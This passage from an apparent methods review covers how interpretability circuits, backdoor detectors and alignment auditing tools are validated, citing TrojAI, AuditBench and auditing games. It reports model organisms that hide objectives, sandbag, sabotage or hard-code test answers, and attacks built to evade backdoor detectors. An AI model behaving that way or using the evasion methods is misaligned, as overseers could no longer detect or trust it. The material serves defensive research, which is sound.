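They suggest that the choice of connections is sensitive to sampling noise, while the general mechanism survives changes of wording better. The comparison cannot support this, because something other than random sampling must have changed. The bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh samples, so the first two rows should be about equal if the datasets had the same size and make-up. The circuits' quality also differed. On the indirect-object task, circuits found in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but only 15% in the runs on fresh datasets.

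Overlap also varied widely around the averages. GPT-2 small had an overlap of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement because the circuit had only one connection. The lowest bootstrap overlap was 0.33, for the instruction-tuned Llama on greater-than.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects, but the two most striking figures need context. Both come from the instruction-tuned Llama and compare one circuit with a representative circuit from seven settings. On greater-than, the overlap was 0.086, or 3 shared connections out of 35. One circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 10/28 = 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the whole of the smaller one. The two runs also replaced values in different ways, which changes what is being estimated as well as the estimate. On the indirect-object task, the overlap was 0.071, or 1 connection out of 14,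 but both circuits were poor ones that disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts.

It helps to report the index with a random baseline and a measure of how much of the smaller circuit is contained in the larger. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, gives both. On the indirect-object task, its circuits from different random seeds had a median overlap of 0.53, which is 205 times what random circuits of the same sizes would have. Typically, 93% of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one, so much of the mismatch was a difference in size.

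Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They rightly stress that the 0.8 threshold is tentative. Two circuits of seven connections that differ by a single swap have an overlap of 6/8 = 0.75, so they fail. A circuit of 20 connections would also fail if 15 were always present and the finder filled the last five places at random from ten near-tied candidates. Its average overlap would be 0.78, even though three quarters of it never changes. Reporting how often each connection appears would be more informative. Across 330 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small with varying settings, only 464 of the 32,491 connections ever appeared, and seven were in more than 80% of the circuits.

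A better formula can also reduce some of what looks like sampling noise. EAP-IG treats a connection's value as if it changed at a steady rate between the two prompts. Suppose the value instead rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there, and the gradient is 1 during the rise and 0 afterwards. If the connection's effect adds to the others, its true effect is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 0.5. Wu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the change during that step, which gives 1. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000, and the circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with their formula as with EAP-IG, and sometimes more.

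### Does instability mean there is no single circuit?

Méloux and colleagues do not treat this instability as proof of non-identifiability. Their data can't separate non-identifiability from sampling or approximation error, because nobody knows the right circuit for GPT-2 small or Llama, and the researchers did not compute exact scores for a whole population of prompts.

The way the overlap changes with sample size can help distinguish sampling error from exact ties. If the candidates near the threshold have slightly different true scores, enough data will separate them and the overlap will approach 1, but if their true scores are exactly tied, each new sample will break the tie differently and the overlap will level off below 1. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that the overlap between circuits in vision transformers rises steadily with dataset size, which suggests that sampling error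 is at least part of the cause there.

Full overlap across samples would not prove that the circuit is unique. Suppose either of two routes can produce the answer equally well, but one scores 1.1 and the other 1.0. With enough data, a finder that keeps only the highest-scoring route will return the first one every time. A biased formula can also converge on the same wrong circuit in every sample.

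To settle the matter, a researcher would need to run the first three steps of the procedure on a model with a known circuit, such as the compiled fraction program. If the sampled circuits converge on the known one, the instability was an estimation failure. If circuits are tied on their exact scores, no sample will break the tie. No published study appears to have run this whole test.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes closest. Its main experiment used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task. In this task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and must later continue "A B C" with "D". The words came from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. Connections differed between circuits from different bands, and also between repeated runs on the same band. Yet connections specific to one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest,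 the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper concludes that ACDC is probably sampling from a set of equally valid circuits.

That conclusion would be weak if the tests could not detect a real difference, so the study included a positive control. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same pipeline then detected differences in both structure and function. In this control, the two mechanisms are known to differ, but the complete circuit and the exact population scores are not known. The control supports the claim that the circuits for rare and common words do the same job, but it does not show how much of their structural variation is noise.

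### Changing the prompts or the ablation

Step 4 can reveal systematic differences between prompts that look like noise. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They saw similar dependence on templates in the other tasks and in a second model. Pooling the templates and adding prompts would only give a more precise average of scores that may belong to different circuits.

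Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list all the ways of phrasing it. The copying experiment is a reason for caution about this conclusion, because circuits that share few connections can still be interchangeable. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would test directly whether they are. Wu and colleagues do report one failure, in which patching with a circuit from another prompt encouraged singular verbs instead of the intended plural ones.

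The choice of ablation also changes the target. For the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings returned the same six-connection circuit on the indirect-object task, but that circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts under one ablation and 82% under another.

Miller and colleagues traced several such effects in the faithfulness score of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. One was at least partly due to sampling. The original test replaced values with averages over about seven examples per template, and the score rose steadily with more examples. Other choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections and how to average over prompts, define different quantities, so more data would not make the scores agree.

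The order of averaging alone can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 2, 2 and 0.01 on three prompts, and the circuit prefers it by 2, 2 and 0.51. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 112%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 1,767%, because the third prompt scores 5,100%. Miller and colleagues saw individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu and colleagues later confirmed that extreme scores usually come from prompts where the model has almost no preference. A validator should choose the formula before seeing any results, and check that the model's preference is not close to zero.

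### Tests and guarantees for a single circuit

Resampling tests the method that finds circuits, but a researcher who already has a circuit may want to test that particular one. In the three strict tests by Shi and colleagues, described with the compiled models, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. They did not study how often a flawed circuit passes, but a rough calculation is easy for the equivalence test. Their tolerance allows the circuit to beat the full model on anywhere from 40% to 60% of prompts. If a circuit actually loses on 70%, a binomial test at the 5% level would let it pass 89% of the time with 20 prompts and about 10% of the time with 200.

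Shi and colleagues also designed two looser tests, which a circuit passes only if there is enough evidence in its favor. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit matches the model better than random circuits do, and the *partial necessity* test checks whether removing it does more harm than removing a random circuit. A small sample of random circuits therefore makes these tests harder to pass. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections. But both contain many connections they don't need, since removing about 20% of the first circuit's and 50% of the second's made little difference to faithfulness.

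Strangely, in the necessity tests of both circuits, replacing the whole model's values with those from a contrasting prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the values to zero instead, so they warn against judging a circuit by the damage from removing it.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) is one of two 2026 papers that replace sampling with guarantees. Its method joins the network and its circuit into one larger network, then uses verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a continuous region. A similar proof covers a whole range of replacement values. These proofs remove sampling error from the faithfulness check within that region. Circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs had much weaker guarantees, and tiny input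 changes could make them unfaithful. So far the proofs cover only small vision models.

A search can fail even when its check is perfect. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six nodes whose outputs combine by XOR to reproduce the second of two inputs. The first node equals the second input, and the next two both equal the first input, so those two cancel. A circuit of these three nodes is faithful, and removing any one of them makes it unfaithful. An algorithm that tries one removal at a time will stop there, although the first node is enough by itself.

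Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee stability instead. Their procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs any circuit finder on the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if a high enough proportion of the runs include it, rejects it if a high enough proportion leave it out, and otherwise abstains. If $\tau$ is the required proportion, then with 99.9% confidence each firm decision would stay the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

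$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the paper's default for vision models, $r$ is 1. The highest value of $r$ it reports is 59, which by the formula requires deleting at least 98.8% of the examples in each run. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched the model's accuracy with 13% of the connections, whereas ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%.

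The guarantee covers only a few edits to the dataset, so it does not extend to the resampling that Méloux and colleagues studied, in which a fresh sample replaces nearly every prompt. The theorem also covers only stability, although Anani and colleagues say that their circuits provably reflect the concept and not artefacts of the dataset. The connection that carries token positions in the compiled fraction program is a counterexample to that claim. Patching with values from other inputs always gives it a score of 0, so a finder that relies on those scores would leave it out of every run, and the procedure would certify the exclusion of a connection that the program needs.

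## Testing backdoor detectors on models with planted backdoors

Most backdoor detectors judge a whole model, so researchers test them on a sample of models rather than inputs. They train many models, plant a backdoor in about half of them, and have the detector estimate the probability that each model is poisoned.

The largest such test was TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models, from networks with a few layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The tests ran in rounds, each with its own task. Developers received labelled models to train their detectors on, then submitted the detectors as software. A government laboratory ran the software, without network access, on test models that the developers never saw.

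The main score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model above a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes and equals 0.69 if the detector always answers 50%. In one image round, a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it ranked models better than chance even though its probabilities were far worse than always answering 50%. Recalibrating those probabilities could fix the cross-entropy but would not improve the ROC-AUC.

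A typical image trigger was a coloured polygon that made the model mistake one traffic sign for another. Other triggers were filters that tinted the whole picture, or polygons that worked only in one position. The test teams also put polygons that were not meant to trigger anything on some signs and left those signs correctly labelled, so that the model could not learn to react to any polygon. A validator should also measure the *attack success rate*, the proportion of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. If it is near zero, the model did not learn the backdoor, and marking the model as poisoned is a label error.

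### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model:

1. Collect reference models that are known to be clean or poisoned.
2. Summarise each layer's weights, for example by their minimum, maximum, mean, spread and largest singular values.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these summaries.
4. Apply it to the suspect model.

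One variant can work without reference models. If a trigger sends every input to the same class, the final layer has to map a much wider range of activations to that class than to the others. In most common architectures those activations can't be negative, so the class ends up with unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up the weights for each class and tests whether one total is an outlier.

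The oracle test for weight analysis is to supply unlimited reference models from the same population as the test models. Nobody can do this, but small networks take so little compute that a validator can train thousands and plot ROC-AUC against the number of reference models. If the curve levels off below 1, either the summaries of each layer's weights have lost the information or the classifier can't use it. The summaries do lose a lot, because shuffling the weights within a layer leaves their minimum, maximum, mean and spread unchanged but usually ruins what the layer computes.

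A TrojAI method that applies a linear classifier directly to a model's weights can fail because of its logic. Renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer reorders the weights without changing what the network does, and in networks trained from random starting weights the order is arbitrary. Averaged over many such networks, the difference between the classifier's scores for clean and poisoned models can therefore depend only on totals over the neurons. If a backdoor changes a few neurons but not those totals, adding more reference models won't help the classifier detect it.

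Sorting the weights first, which is a change of method, improved detection on networks trained from random weights. ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that read traffic signs. But sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful information when all the models were fine-tuned from the same original. On one architecture in the September 2022 image round, sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, though over the whole round ROC-AUC was 0.99 with or without it.

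Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. This could be an oracle failure, because a large model may spread a backdoor over so many weights that no summary reveals it. It could also be an estimation failure, because a large model yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more reference models. The learning curve would help distinguish the two.

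### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. In a common version for images, the detector takes clean images $x$ and a candidate target class $t$, then searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that turn the model's answer into $t$ while covering as little of the image as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\ t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

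Here $f$ is the model, $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on patch size. The detector repeats the search for every class. A patch can push almost any image classifier towards almost any class, but a smaller one is enough when the class has a planted trigger. A class that needs an unusually small patch is therefore suspicious.

For the oracle test, the validator skips the search and gives the detector the true trigger. The usual check for a search failure is to compare the trigger's loss with the loss of the patch the search returned. The validator should also compare the true triggers with the best patches found in clean models. If some clean models have patches that score just as well, the criterion can't separate backdoored models from clean ones. A better search would not remove the overlap, because it would only find even better patches in the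 clean models.

TrojAI provides examples of both kinds of failure. In one poisoned model, the patch for the true target class stayed larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation, so a detector that stopped earlier would have judged the model clean. K-Arm, which keeps returning to the most promising-looking classes, eventually found the target class, and cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with searching every class in full. An attacker can also cause search failures deliberately. The GRASP attack changes how the model responds near triggered inputs so that gradients no longer lead the search to the trigger, although the trigger still works.

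A filter that tints the whole image, used as a backdoor trigger, causes an oracle failure. Its mask covers every pixel, so a rule that looks for small patches ranks it last even when given the true trigger. Fixing this requires a different criterion, such as one that allows changes of colour or style.

### Interpretability tools that had the trigger

In an early test that came close to giving away the answer, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*). Four used a patch as the trigger, four used a visual style, and four used an ordinary object, such as a fork that made the model label the image "cicada".

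Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature attribution tools on images that already contained a patch trigger, so the tools did not have to search for it. They measured how well each tool's scores matched the patch's location in 100 images, and compared the result with that of a simple edge detector, which does not use the model. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

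This result rules out a failure to find the trigger, but the experiment is not a full oracle test. Several of the tools estimate their scores from random samples, so noise may explain some of their errors. The answer key also marks the whole patch as important. If the model reacts only to the eyes of a smiley face, a tool that correctly highlights just the eyes will score lower because the label is wrong. Covering different parts of the patch and measuring the attack success rate would show which parts belong in the answer key.

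The second test withheld the triggers. Nine tools produced images intended to resemble them, and 100 people per tool tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no tool raised people's average success rate above 50%. None of the tools worked for the style triggers.

Those failures could have come from the search, the criterion or the people looking at the images. The object triggers suggest that the criterion was at least partly responsible. The fork worked on only 31% of images, whereas the patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100%. Any artificial pattern that produces "cicada" more reliably than a fork does will score higher than the true trigger, and a better search will make such patterns easier to find. A method that looks for whatever changes the output most will therefore have difficulty detecting a weak backdoor, even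 with unlimited computation. Casper and colleagues point out that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### How detectors did in TrojAI

By the end of the programme, detectors were much better than these early results might suggest, but the best approach depended on how the test models had been made. The table compares the best reported ROC-AUC for each approach in three rounds:

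| Round | Architectures | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two object-detection rounds had the same kind of task, but the first used one dataset and the second used several. One competing team suggests that the first round favoured classifiers trained on reference models. The linear method described above fell from 0.96 in the first round to 0.52 in the second, barely better than guessing. With 121 reference models spread over several datasets and architectures, there may have been too few of each kind, or backdoors may leave different traces in each. Training more reference models for one combination of dataset and architecture would show whether scarcity was the problem.

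The test teams also checked for overfitting by comparing each detector's results on the training models, the test models and a held-out set. One team's early submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, so the early mistakes were at least partly estimation failures. Detectors did not do much better on the test models than on the held-out ones, so the teams had not tuned their detectors to the leaderboard by submitting repeatedly.

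All three sets came from the same round, though, so their models were made with the same recipe. When the test teams ran submissions on other rounds, many did badly. No detector submitted to the third round did well on the fourth, and one that did well on the fourth failed on the second and third. One team's later submissions generalised more widely, which shows that the problem can be reduced.

### When the planted models are unrepresentative

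These failures don't fit neatly into either of the two main categories. Suppose planting a backdoor takes extra training, so that 90% of the poisoned models in a benchmark had long training runs, compared with 10% of the clean ones. A detector that recognises only long training will be right 90% of the time. Testing it on more models from the same benchmark will confirm that figure, as will measuring its accuracy exactly on the whole benchmark population. But if clean and poisoned models elsewhere are equally likely to have had long training, the detector will be right only half the time.

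The sample was large enough, and the rule was sound for the population it came from. The error is treating the planted models as representative. In the notation of the first section, the validator has measured $T(P)$ exactly but needs $T(Q)$, where $Q$ is the population of models people will scan in practice. An oracle test therefore has to specify which population its exact quantities come from.

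TrojAI shows how much a detector's results depend on how the test models were trained. Fine-tuning every model from one public original makes weight analysis much easier, because a detector can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. Training from random weights removes that advantage, and the test teams did so where practical. Both methods are acceptable, but a detector's score under one is weak evidence of how it would do under the other.

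The test teams ran a sensitivity analysis to find out which settings affect detectors. Each round had about 50 recorded settings on average, such as the architecture and the size of the trigger. For each detector, the teams fitted a decision tree that predicts how well the detector does on a model from the settings used to make that model, then measured how much each setting contributes to the prediction. The analysis covers only detectors that already performed well, with a default ROC-AUC threshold of 0.85. The teams also dropped settings that were strongly correlated with others, so a setting may appear important because it is correlated with one they removed. An earlier version of the analysis, based on correlations, produced findings that the decision trees did not reproduce.

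An experiment can do better than an analysis after the fact at showing whether a detector responds to the backdoor or to other differences between models. The validator can train each poisoned model alongside a clean one with the same architecture, starting weights, length of training and data, except for the poisoned examples. A detector that responds only to properties the two models share will score 0.5, which is chance. Holding out whole categories, such as one architecture or one type of trigger, tests whether the detector works on categories it was not developed on.

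### Natural trojans

The clean models can be unrepresentative too. Models sometimes learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them *natural trojans*. When trigger inversion finds one in a clean model, the benchmark counts a false alarm. That is fair if the target is whether someone planted a backdoor, but if it is whether a small change to the input can take control of the model, the detector was right and the "clean" label is wrong.

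Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method, is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It identifies the neurons that distinguish ordinary images of the two classes. If a reconstructed trigger works mainly through those neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved one existing detector's accuracy by 17% to 41%. A trigger's success rate alone is a poor guide to whether it was planted. In object-detection models, reconstructed triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, and clean models also have patches that succeed more than 50% of the time.

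The test teams made their models as accurate and as resistant to such patches as they reasonably could, so that detectors would not confuse ordinary errors with backdoors. This makes the comparison cleaner but probably makes false alarms rarer than they would be among models in everyday use. TrojAI also has 28,235 leftover models, some surplus and some too inaccurate to include. Running detectors on the inaccurate ones would give a higher and perhaps more realistic rate of false alarms.

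### Detectors for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text because the search must choose among discrete words, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. BAIT, the most successful method in TrojAI's language-model detection rounds, looks for the attacker's output instead. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds each token in the model's vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model is unusually confident in one particular continuation.

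On 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from trigger search. It scored 1.00 in TrojAI, but that round had only 12 test models, and a detector that classifies 80% of models correctly would get all 12 right 7% of the time. BAIT also assumes that the backdoor has a fixed target text. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code in different words each time, BAIT has no single sentence to find, however many prompts it uses. This may be why Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem despite the perfect score.

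Detectors can also check inputs one at a time while the model is in use. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested such a detector on two 7-billion-parameter language models, using five text-classification datasets and four types of attack. It asks the model for a label and a short reason, then measures how much of the reason's wording comes from the input. A trigger changes the label but leaves the rest of the input unchanged, so the reason tends to drift from what the input says. The detector flags an input if the drift is greater than in about 95% of clean examples with the same predicted label. It outperformed every method they compared it with, for every combination of model, dataset and attack.

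The detector estimates its thresholds from 256 clean examples, so a task with four equally common labels leaves about 64 for each threshold. The true false alarm rate for a label will then typically miss the intended 5% by two or three percentage points. More clean examples would reduce that error, but they would not help against an attacker who also trains the model to give well-grounded reasons for the wrong label. Liu and Zou tried this attack and added further checks, such as asking the model to classify only the evidence it had quoted. These checks recovered some of the signal, but not all of it.

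### What a defender can do in theory

A benchmark can only include backdoors that somebody thought to plant. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what any detector could achieve against any attacker. Like Liu and Zou, they consider a defender who has to judge a particular input. They chose this case because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient defender who has only the model. Their game has four steps:

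1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

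The trigger must be random. If the attacker could pick $f$ after seeing the trigger, they could make $f$ the odd function and $f^*$ the normal one. The two cases can then look exactly alike, so the answer is not identifiable.

With unlimited computation, the result depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

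$$\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of error is on the order of 0.1%. If it affects one input in 1,000, the guarantee is gone.

The winning strategy is to learn a new function from random examples of the original function's behaviour and compare the two functions' answers on the suspect input. A small sample probably contains no backdoored inputs, so the new function predicts the clean function's answer. Repeating this and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors. The strategy fails, even with unlimited computation, when the class is so flexible that its functions can memorise about $1/\varepsilon$ separate inputs, because the other inputs then provide no information about the right answer on the trigger.

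Limited computation is another obstacle. Any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, by the same strategy. But Christiano and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. An attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether it contains a special case for the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would still win, so this resembles a search failure, where the evidence is in the circuit but takes too long to find.

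Some defences don't need to learn anything. For a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, the defender only has to measure the depth that the suspect input reaches. In a tree with 1,000 end points, the chance that a random input reaches a depth of 31 or more is at most $1{,}000/2^{31}$, or about one in two million. Suppose a backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{50}$. The clean and backdoored trees give different answers on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees, so the depths of those two paths must add up to at least 50. The path in the clean tree is shorter than 20 with a probability of about 99.9%, and in that case the path in the backdoored tree is at least 31 deep.

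The same idea can fail on logical formulas. A detector might flag an input if it gives some gate a combination of values that random inputs almost never produce there. Christiano and colleagues give a formula whose backdoor affects a single input, yet every gate receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. The detector would miss this backdoor even with the exact frequencies. The formula can be rewritten in an equivalent form with a part that switches on for only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs, where $n$ is the number of input variables, so a detector that rewrote the formula first could catch the backdoor.

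## Testing auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours

A backdoor detector estimates whether a model is poisoned, while auditing tools are meant to help find out what a model is hiding, such as a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Most of these tools return transcripts, lists of words or feature labels, which a person or an AI agent must interpret to identify the behaviour. An audit can therefore fail even when the tool works as intended.

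### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. A second team, which doesn't know the behaviour, has to identify it by investigating the model with an agreed set of tools. The first team knows what it trained into the model, so it can check the second team's answer.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had the hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated scorer used in its training. According to *AuditBench*, three of four human teams discovered this objective. The teams used sparse autoencoders, among other techniques.

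People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the figure to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

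Some games include harmless models, which lets researchers count false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. After a further 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they had classified two correctly.

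An auditor flipping coins would get 2.5 right on average but would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the first result does not show that the tools were misleading. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models (five of them from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few for statistical guarantees.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* uses an agent instead of human auditors, and 56 models instead of one. The models are all based on Llama 3.3 70B and cover 14 behaviours, with four models for each. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing it. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half the models and a stronger one for the rest.

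The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and another model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of target model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

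| Tool added to plain chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its answer. In the batched versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. Petri is a separate AI auditor that holds many test conversations and summarises them. Honesty steering is intended to make the target more honest by adding a vector to its activations.

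Five of the tools, including honesty steering and sparse autoencoders, read or change the target's internals. On the easiest models, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations and had the weaker training, they changed it by less than one percentage point. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 points on the conversation models. On the conversation models with the stronger training, which were the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

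The scoring is lenient and does not penalise false alarms, because every model in the suite has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. An agent that always listed the same ten common suspicions would sometimes succeed. A simple control would be to have the agent write ten guesses without contact with the target, and subtract that success rate from the others.

### Whether the tool or its user failed

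The researchers also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on fixed prompts and passed each output to a judge model that had been given the true behaviour. The judge model assessed whether the output pointed to the behaviour clearly enough for an auditor to follow up. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results, which *AuditBench* calls the *tool-to-agent gap*.

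The static check is close to an oracle test of the tool, because the reader already knows the answer. If this reader finds no evidence, a better agent is unlikely to find any either. The agent run tests the tool and the agent together, so it can also reveal failures in how the agent uses the tool.

Suppose a tool's output contains the evidence with probability $e$. The agent names the behaviour with probability $u$ if the evidence is there and $g$ if it isn't. The overall success rate is then

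$$s = e\,u + (1-e)\,g$$

With made-up values of $e = 0.8$, $u = 0.5$ and $g = 0.1$, the agent succeeds 42% of the time. A perfect tool would raise this only to 50%, while a perfect user would raise it to 82%. A validator who saw only the 42% could easily spend months improving the tool, when improving the agent's use of it could help more.

In the static check, a judge who knows the answer may see evidence that isn't there. To measure this, a validator can show the judge outputs from a model with a different behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used a control of this kind and set aside results that did not exceed it. AuditBench's two tests used different outputs for some tools. The static check of sparse autoencoders used a single prompt ("What is your goal?"), whereas the agent received features from 50 prompts. This difference could explain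 part of the gap.

*AuditBench* gives three explanations for the gap. One is that agents don't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never tried it. Agents with this single-prompt version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on document-trained behaviours that the batched version reliably revealed.

Noisy output can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised. The summaries did help agents find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But agents with the summaries found a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with plain chat.

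Finally, an agent may see the evidence but not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

The tool itself causes some of the distraction, because models under honesty steering often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. If no reader can distinguish a false confession from a true one, the failure is in the tool.

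Giving the same output to a different reader is a more direct test for use failure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, but its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left this out.

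Averages are a poor way to look for rare behaviour. If a saboteur scores 10 in one conversation out of 100 and 2 in the rest, its average is 2.08, while a benign model that always scores 2 averages 2. With more conversations, we could measure this small difference more precisely, but it wouldn't get larger.

### More runs or more models

*AuditBench* highlights a case where sparse autoencoders helped an agent audit an easy model that opposes AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 with plain chat. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

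The Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion in a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 1 success in 16 it runs from 1% to 28%, and for 8 in 16 from 28% to 72%. The intervals just touch, but a direct comparison of the two rates (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of about 0.015.

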